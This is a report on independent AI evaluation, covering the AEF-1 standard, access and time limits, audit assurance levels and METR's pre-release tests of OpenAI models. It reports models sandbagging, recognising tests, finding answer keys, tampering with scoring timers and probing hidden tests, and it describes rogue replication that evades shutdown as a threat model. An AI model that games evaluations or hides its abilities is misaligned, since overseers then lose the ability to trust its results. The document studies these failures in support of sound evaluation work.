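# AI evaluation bodies: what they need to be trustworthy, and how practice compares

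## Who evaluates AI systems and what their results must show

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models and systems to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and whether their safeguards work. Developers test their own models, and nonprofits, other companies and government institutes test them too. Third-party evaluation is testing by a body that neither built the system nor belongs to its developer. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require more than this for an evaluation to count as independent. Evaluators must be free to use their own judgement on methods and results and to publish without undue influence, and they must be able to repeat their tests and sustain their work over time.

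Regulators, customers and insurers cannot directly observe what happens inside a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), so they rely on evaluators' findings. This report covers the conditions that make those findings trustworthy and whether existing evaluation bodies meet them. The conditions fall into four groups. Independence depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who decides whether the results are published. Access covers what the evaluator can see and for how long. Staffing means having enough people with the right skills. Methods concern whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

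### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model does when it could act well or badly. *SayDo* (2026), a robot-control benchmark, gives a model hazardous tasks in simulation and counts how often the model acts unsafely.

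A safeguard evaluation tests a model's protections. Testers can send the same dangerous requests to the model with its filters running and to a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, to see how much the filters stop.

Different results inform different decisions. A model with strong hacking skills may still be fit to sell if it reliably refuses to use them for members of the public, so the safeguard test matters more when the capability score is high. Lying, or doing things nobody assigned, is a different kind of problem, and a developer that finds it may disclose it or postpone the release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

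### One evaluation, from question to report

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so they choose stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory procedure or a planning task that experts can grade, and decide beforehand what score would worry them. The value of the result depends heavily on these choices, because a model could answer every written question and still be little use to someone working in a lab.

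Before testing, evaluators agree terms with the developer: which version of the model they get, with or without its filters, for how many days, and what they may publish. They build the test environment, write the prompts, give the model tools and run each task several times, because the model's answers vary. After grading, they read the transcripts, because a refusal, a broken tool and a real lack of ability can all produce a score of zero. Evaluators can only tell these causes apart by reading the transcript, and sometimes even that is not enough. The report should give the score, the test conditions and the evaluators' view of what the score means outside the test.

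AEF-1, a written standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that evaluators often need at least 20 business days, but in practice they often get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. NPR reports, from SecureBio's own disclosure, that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit and then received only four business days. Other evaluators told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

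The public usually learns of findings through the developer's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, though some evaluators also publish in full on their own sites. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards often omit details of the method and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. Without the details of the method, readers cannot tell whether a negative result came from careful testing.

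### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff have the deepest access and the clearest conflict of interest. At a Stanford workshop in 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

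A developer can also pay an outside firm to test its system. The firm brings an outside perspective, but the developer may control what is made public. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that paid a consultancy to audit its product and then managed how the results reached the public.

Outside evaluators invited by a developer need not be paid for the test, but they work on the developer's terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that payment can create a conflict of interest, that an unpaid invitation can still carry limits on reporting, and that the company sets the terms in both cases. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties on deeper tests only "when available and feasible",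 a phrase that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes in giving the company a low mark for outside replication. Evaluators may also soften a report because they want to be invited back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

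Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees and can draw on the state's security expertise, but this does not give them a legal right to access developers' models. The British institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements and cannot legally compel a company to share one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Academics, journalists and hobbyists can test a public product without an invitation, and their record is good. Raji and colleagues credit one such project, Gender Shades, with revealing that the US government's own tests of facial recognition had for years not measured differences between demographic groups. The official testers had therefore missed that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. But uninvited researchers see only what the public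 sees, usually after release, and they risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

Unlike the model tests described above, an audit examines the company. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities, technologies and claims, to give assurance that what it has stated is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. (They use "evaluation" broadly enough to cover organisations too, and an audit in their sense may well include model tests.) Testing the public model can establish that a filter stops a known attack, but an auditor needs logs, documents and interviews to find out whether the company also runs that filter on the copy its own engineers use. Illinois's 2026 law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, separately, to hire an auditor each year to check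 their compliance. Few outsiders have had enough access to audit developers well, since most third-party evaluations, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), have not reached developers' live internal systems.

### How a test can give the wrong answer

A test can miss a danger that exists (a false negative) or report one that does not (a false positive). The evaluator's access to the model affects both kinds of error. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity, and can train it further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two, which gives partial views such as the probabilities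 behind each word of output.

Limited access mostly produces false negatives. An evaluator who has only the public product runs into its filters and usage limits, and a refusal hides what the model could have done. Limited access can also produce false positives, because an evaluator who lacks the time to re-run a surprising result, or doesn't know how the developer set up the model, may overstate what it can do. Developers have a reason to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that even grey-box access can reveal a model's size and architecture, but they think safeguards from other industries would probably contain the risk.

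Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A low score after little elicitation reflects the tester's effort more than the model's ability, and a determined criminal may put in more effort than the tester did. But further training can add skills as well as uncover them, so the tester may measure a more dangerous model than the one the developer plans to release.

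A model may also sandbag, or perform below its real ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to see whether evaluators would notice. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team could give models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

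The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they caught the other sandbagger but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Training on a single correct worked example from the test was enough to restore the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Removing it is arguably what matters in a capability evaluation, since the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. But this requires the right to train the model, which black-box access does not include. The contest was also small, and its sandbagging models were artificial. Taylor and colleagues warn that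 a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that results from a model's own reasoning.

Test awareness, the ability of a model to tell a test from ordinary use, is harder to remove by training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. The study measured what models can recognise when asked, not how often they raise the question unprompted and act on the answer.

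When models act on the belief that they are being tested, the results can be wrong in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. It may hide an ability, or cheat and appear to have one. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts a case of cheating that Anthropic reported in March 2026. During a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was on and found the answer key.

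How much a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts results in general is unsettled. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of those where it didn't. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because the most blatant hazards also look most like tests. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode a model noted that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, then poured the chemical anyway.

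An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence of cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress talk of being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Declining was probably honest, but it left everyone without a finding, and an evaluator with black-box access cannot run Anthropic's experiment to get one.

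### From the first calls for outside audits to autumn 2026

Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that proposed laws relied too much on internal audits that companies commissioned and controlled. The AI systems at issue were then mostly tools for hiring, policing or face recognition. The researchers surveyed audits in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to reach confidential information, while AI auditors had almost none. Outside tests of frontier models began soon afterwards. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR, early access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers could not train the model further and did not have the final version. Britain founded its institute that November, and ten other countries have since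 set up similar bodies. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testing was still voluntary and concentrated among a few developers by December 2025, and most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user.

Demand for independent evaluation rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents attacked the systems of real businesses and governments during tests. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies. California passed one law on standards for independent verifiers and another creating a register of auditors, and nearly 30 countries backed a statement calling for independent evaluation. The supply of evaluators has not kept up. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimated that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports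 that too few people have the right skills to staff the strongest of the audit schemes American legislators have proposed.

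## The AEF-1 standard and other written minimum conditions

In December 2025, well before this rise in demand, a group of evaluation organisations set out the conditions they need to do reliable work in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The document comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the San Francisco nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* lists it as "a standard and checklist". According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum had eight founding members, including METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and a Princeton University project that tests AI agents. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the EU, endorsed the standard's key provisions. Conrad Stosz, the lead author, chairs the Forum. He was previously acting director of the American government's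 testing institute, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for the launch event in San Diego.

### What AEF-1 requires

Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a way to check whether a specific evaluation met minimum conditions, so an organisation can meet them in one test and miss them in the next because a developer gave it less time. They summarise the conditions as access, resources, analytic autonomy (the evaluator's freedom to choose its questions and methods and state its own conclusions) and transparent methods. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, also lists conflicts of interest and the protection of sensitive information, and has published how it meets each condition. Its practices expand on the standard, so another evaluator could probably comply with less.

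AEF-1 requires at least open-ended querying, a form of black-box access in which evaluators can send the model whatever inputs they choose. It treats access to the model's internals as ideal but does not require it. This minimum is low because it does not include the right to train the model, which is the remedy that worked against sandbagging.

SecureBio asks developers for more access. It wants a version of the model close to the one they will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what someone who got around the safeguards could do. If a developer refuses these requests, SecureBio states in its public report that its access was insufficient.

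Evaluators must also have enough computing power for iterative and exploratory testing, and enough time to be thorough. Exploratory testing takes a lot of both because evaluators can't fully plan it in advance. If a model solves a task in an unexpected way, they have to write and run new tasks to find out whether it was luck.

SecureBio sometimes asks a developer to cover the cost of an assessment, and it discloses whether it took money. To limit conflicts of interest, it also refuses any payment that depends on the results and doesn't give developers organisational or financial control over its research.

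Analytic autonomy covers the scope of the evaluation, the methods and the presentation of the results. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. The developer sees each report before publication so that it can point out confidential business information, but it has no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio found with Astra that freedom to choose the scope is less useful when time is short.

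A report should let readers judge the test for themselves. SecureBio names the evaluations it ran, the software and tools it used, and the versions of the model it had, and says how long it had them. If time or access fell short, it explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk, and readers have to decide how much to discount the result. It withholds protected intellectual property and details that could help someone build a weapon, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

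Evaluators mostly vouch for their own compliance. SecureBio says it has adopted AEF-1 and follows it in every assessment, but no established accreditation programme existed to confirm such statements when Brundage and colleagues called for one in January 2026.

Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee a good test. SecureBio lists several safeguards it uses in addition to AEF-1. It keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on tasks that others have seen. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them. SecureBio also puts unique pieces of text, called canary strings, in its test files so that leaked files are easy to find. It gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks.

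### What a ten-day test can establish

How much time and compute evaluators need depends on what they want to claim. Suppose they want to know how often an AI agent breaks into a machine it has no permission to use while doing a routine job on a computer network. They run the job n times and see no break-ins. If the true rate of break-ins is p per run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ.

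For 95% confidence, the evaluators find the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no break-ins in n runs is 5%. If the true rate were higher, they would have seen at least one break-in more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 100 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

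The table also shows how easily a small test misses a rare failure, and how long it takes to read the transcripts at ten minutes each.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% | under 2 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 74% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 500 hours |

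If the evaluators have ten business days and need three to set up the environment and two to write the report, they have five left for testing. If each run takes two hours and the developer's usage limits allow five runs at once, they can complete 300 runs by testing day and night. Two people can just about read the transcripts in those five days.

If all 300 runs are clean, the evaluators can report with 95% confidence that this version of the model fails at this job less than about 1% of the time. That may not be very reassuring, because if customers give the model a million such jobs a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 break-ins daily.

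More compute helps up to a point. With 50 runs at once, the team could complete 3,000 in the same five days, but it would need about 13 people to read them all. Software can do a first reading, though it may miss subtle cases. Any extra days would all go to testing, because setting up and writing would still take five. In the 20 business days that AEF-1 mentions, the time for testing would therefore triple, and the team could complete 900 runs, for a bound of about 0.3%.

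The bound for each job also gets much weaker when the runs are split among different jobs. If the team divides its 300 runs among 30 jobs, with ten runs each, it can still claim an average failure rate below about 1% across that mixture, but the bound for any single job rises to 26%. The model could fail at one of the jobs a fifth of the time without the team noticing.

Showing that a model can fail takes much less time than showing that it doesn't. A single break-in, even on the first morning, proves that the model can do it. One break-in in 300 runs also raises the upper bound on the break-in rate to about 1.6%. If the developer then changes the model to fix the problem, the evaluators have a new model to test and should start counting runs again, which they rarely have time to do in ten days.

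The calculation assumes that the runs resemble real use and that failures happen at random, and both assumptions can be wrong. Extra runs do not correct for test awareness or weak elicitation, so evaluators also need time to build realistic test environments and improve their prompts.

### AI Assurance Levels

Even a very low bound applies only to one version of one model, and it doesn't establish whether the developer keeps its safety promises. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

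At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an audit at this level would reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between a company's stated policies and its behaviour.

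At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of the company's relevant systems, processes and risks. AAL-4 involves years of continuous auditing with access to all internal information, and is meant to let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level technically or organisationally feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 within a year.

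The earlier question of whether a company runs its safety filter on its engineers' copy of the model shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the filter on the public model and accept the company's word about the internal one. At AAL-2, the auditor might check the internal logs. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the logs were genuine and complete, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a whole company.

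The levels distinguish between evaluations that meet the same minimum conditions. Two evaluations can both meet AEF-1 but deserve different amounts of confidence, because one used only open-ended queries and the other had full access to the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, because a change to the model or the surrounding software can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. In the example of the 300 runs, the finding would expire when the developer updated the model.

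### Guidance from governments

Governments have also written guidance for evaluators, though it deals more with measurement and reporting than with independence. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* for its members and third-party evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The guidance covers only automated evaluations, so it excludes company audits and studies of how much a model helps a human novice.

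Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects shared practices to make evaluations easier to compare. This would help with a common problem, where two institutes test the same model with different tools and numbers of attempts, get different scores, and leave readers unable to tell whether they disagree about the model or just ran different tests. But the document is guidance, and better measurement does not give evaluators more time for testing or the right to publish their results.

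The members have also found some questions hard to settle. UK AISI reports that participants at a network meeting discussed what evaluators should prioritise when money, staff and time are short, including how much effort to put into elicitation. They thought report templates could be useful but were unsure how flexible to make them. They also left open how much evaluators should share, since a detailed account of methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

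*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department for innovation and industry, recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and give enough detail for others to repeat their work. They should also explain why they developed the test, which risks or opportunities it addresses, what aspect of the model it is meant to examine and in which contexts the results apply. Readers can then judge whether the tasks, data and scoring suited the purpose. This advice complements AEF-1's rules on transparency, because readers need to know both how the evaluators ran the test and what they meant to learn.

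### The developers' account

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, published its own account, the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, in August 2025. The report describes how member firms use outside assessment "where appropriate". To assess risk, the firms' own staff first test what a model can do and then test whether the protections against misuse are adequate. Outside assessors can support either stage.

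The industry body describes three things assessors can do. They can examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. They can apply independent methods to see whether they reach the same answer. Or they can contribute knowledge the developer lacks, for example about biological weapons. Examining the developer's tests can uncover careless mistakes and unsupported claims, but it starts from the tests the developer chose to run. An assessor with independent methods is more likely to notice a danger the developer never thought to test for.

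The developer decides whether to bring in outside evaluators, when to do so, and how deep the assessment goes. The Frontier Model Forum says the timing and depth should suit the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. This flexibility makes sense because a test of an early version may reveal little about the finished model, a minor update may not need a month of outside work, and the developer knows its own release schedule and security needs best. But it also lets a developer call in evaluators too late to change anything.

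AEF-1 lets the evaluator decide scope and method. Brundage and colleagues would likewise let auditors define their own measures and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. Kalkar and colleagues would divide this power in the case of independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems. Before testing, an IVO would record a plan with the questions it wants to answer and the information it needs. The designating authority would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision on any dispute with the company.

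The approaches also differ on publication. SecureBio publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate, to prevent a developer from quoting its findings out of context. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Kalkar and colleagues want every evaluation to produce a public statement with fixed sections, including its limitations. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders who get non-public information today typically work under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the results. Without seeing the contract, readers cannot easily confirm an evaluator's claim to full control over its conclusions.

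### Objections to AEF-1

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 concerns conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who starts an AI company with his sister and money from their father. He gives her his shares, leaves and founds an evaluation organisation funded by his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he will lose the job and any future invitations if his report is critical.

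Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does too little about each of these pressures. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If a competitor of the tested company owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose this, but the standard does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. He also thinks the rules are too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that they let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

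The example is invented, so it tests the rules but is not evidence of how evaluators behave. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines real connections among the Forum's members, of which there were twelve by November. It found that people had moved between these organisations and AI companies, and that a good deal of money came from charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. The head of Guidelight, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties do not prove that anyone softened a finding. A conflict-of-interest rule should still not rely on people behaving well, although SecureBio's public complaint about its short time with Astra suggests that evaluators sometimes criticise a developer they depend on.

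Defenders of AEF-1 can reply that strict rules would leave very few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. This is a fair reason not to exclude everyone who has ever worked for a developer, but a weaker reason to ignore a job offer that arrives during the evaluation, which an evaluator could easily disclose. Brundage and colleagues, whose many co-authors include Stosz, propose waiting periods for people moving between companies and audit work in either direction. The AI Evaluator Forum has also taken a firmer position on ownership for evaluators who work inside a developer. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which it published, states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them.

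The hope of being invited back is a harder problem, and Bak-Coleman argues, probably rightly, that AEF-1 cannot address it. An evaluator can disclose its funding and refuse a payment that depends on the result, but only the developer, or a law that takes the choice away from the developer, can guarantee access to the next model. The same limit applies to the conditions on time and access. A voluntary standard for evaluators can oblige them to report a shortage of time, and perhaps to refuse the work, but it cannot make the developer give them more time.

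Disclosure may still put some pressure on developers, particularly if customers and regulators come to expect evaluations that meet the standard. Kalkar and colleagues suggest making "insufficient evidence" a formal result, so that a company that withheld information would not get a result that looked like a pass. AEF-1's disclosures would be more effective if reports put such a verdict at the top.

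AEF-1 also needs someone to check who complies with it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff, methods or status, and the same objection applies to a standard written by organisations it covers. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The Forum's defenders can reasonably answer that an accreditor needs a standard to apply, and that AEF-1 provides a first draft. But until such a body exists, a careless evaluator can claim to follow AEF-1 as easily as a careful one.

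Many evaluators have trouble meeting even the minimum conditions. Adan and colleagues compared AEF-1 with eight evaluations that involved African evaluators, and none documented all of the standard's conditions for those evaluators. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. The two that came closest, a Ugandan speech-recognition project and a South African study of sentiment in social media, were short of money and did not depend on a developer's permission. AEF-1 can require enough resources for one evaluation, but it does not secure an organisation's income for the next. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes the philanthropic funding that many evaluators rely on as unpredictable and insufficient.

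Researchers who test public products without an invitation need legal protection more than money. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would commit not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at that year's Stanford workshop supported such legal and technical protections. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described getting a model to reveal personal information from its training data and extracting parts of a commercial model. The findings are valuable, but to the company the work can look much like theft. Software security already has legal protections for such research, ways to report flaws and rewards for finding them.

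A safe harbour has to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith auditing only if the auditors follow established best practices, and AEF-1 could supply some of these. Tying protection to AEF-1 would give evaluators a strong reason to adopt the standard, but it would also make protection hardest to get for people with little money and no organisation behind them, including hobbyists who find serious flaws. A broader safe harbour could require conduct that a lone researcher can manage as easily as a large institute, such as reporting flaws privately first and not keeping other people's data.

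## METR's tests of OpenAI models before release

METR has tested a series of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, so readers can follow one evaluator and one developer through several releases. According to its *Careers* page, the nonprofit contributed to AEF-1, so it is fair to judge METR by that standard, although its 2025 tests predate it.

METR studies whether people could lose control of AI agents. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, focused on two developments that could lead to such a loss of control. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without human help and evades shutdown. The report did not cover misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

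### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety came from HCAST, which covers software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. The others were harder research tasks from RE-Bench that require experiments, and short software tasks from a third set that help measure older, weaker models.

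METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, mostly by timing human contractors. The model then attempts the tasks, and METR plots its success rate against the human time. Through these points it fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

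chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that Codex-Max has a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. These estimates imply that b is about 0.8, so the model should complete roughly 91% of ten-minute tasks, 29% of eight-hour tasks and 16% of 20-hour tasks.

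The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works. An employer could not give Codex-Max just any job of under three hours and expect it to succeed half the time. METR has found that agents do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings, so it treats the time horizon as a rough upper bound on practical ability. In METR's earlier randomised trial, described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

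The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models similarly, so comparisons between models are less uncertain than any single estimate. When METR removed seven tasks it considered problematic, the estimate for Codex-Max rose to 3 hours 28 minutes and the estimate for GPT-5 by the same proportion.

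### Three tests in 2025

METR spent 15 days testing o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and the smaller o4-mini. According to the models' system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR tested earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training). It received a subset of OpenAI's own test results, with context to help interpret them. OpenAI's list of what it shared does not include reasoning traces, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers.

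METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half. It also detected cheating in roughly 1% of the model's attempts. In a task that required making an operation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR gave successful cheating a score of zero.

A model that tampers with its score might also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately hides what it can do. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show up there. METR thought that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. The test setup was therefore not robust to sandbagging, and the time horizon measured only the ability that o3 displayed.

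METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 before its release in August. According to OpenAI's system card, the company shared all the key background information METR requested, and METR could read the model's reasoning traces in some assessments. METR used o4-mini to screen 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. However, people who read the traces found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

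METR also gave OpenAI a list of written questions, its "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers are attestations, which are a developer's formal written confirmations of facts that an evaluator cannot check directly. OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that no direct training pressure had taught it to hide misaligned reasoning, and that no known evidence contradicted METR's main results. METR said the answers made it much more confident than it had been in earlier tests.

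METR thought GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to replicate on its own. It acknowledged that its tests had no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could undermine them. But it argued that current models were probably far from able to fake the results without leaving evidence. This is plausible for GPT-5, but the argument gets weaker as models improve, and it relies partly on what OpenAI told METR about the model's training.

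METR's published log of its two-week test of Codex-Max shows how little of a test period may be usable. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and a second version on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second version was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

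OpenAI answered the most critical of METR's written questions in five days. METR stated in its report that it had assumed the answers were true without verifying them. Outsiders rarely get such answers, but the report's conclusions depend on OpenAI's honesty and its knowledge of its own systems.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's access had improved by the time OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports having access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model with its own coding software and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier assessment of the company. METR published its findings on 26 June, the day OpenAI announced the model. Most customers could not use it yet, because OpenAI was starting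 with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

But METR could not produce a usable time horizon. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the task's secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

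METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

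Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, but counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do.

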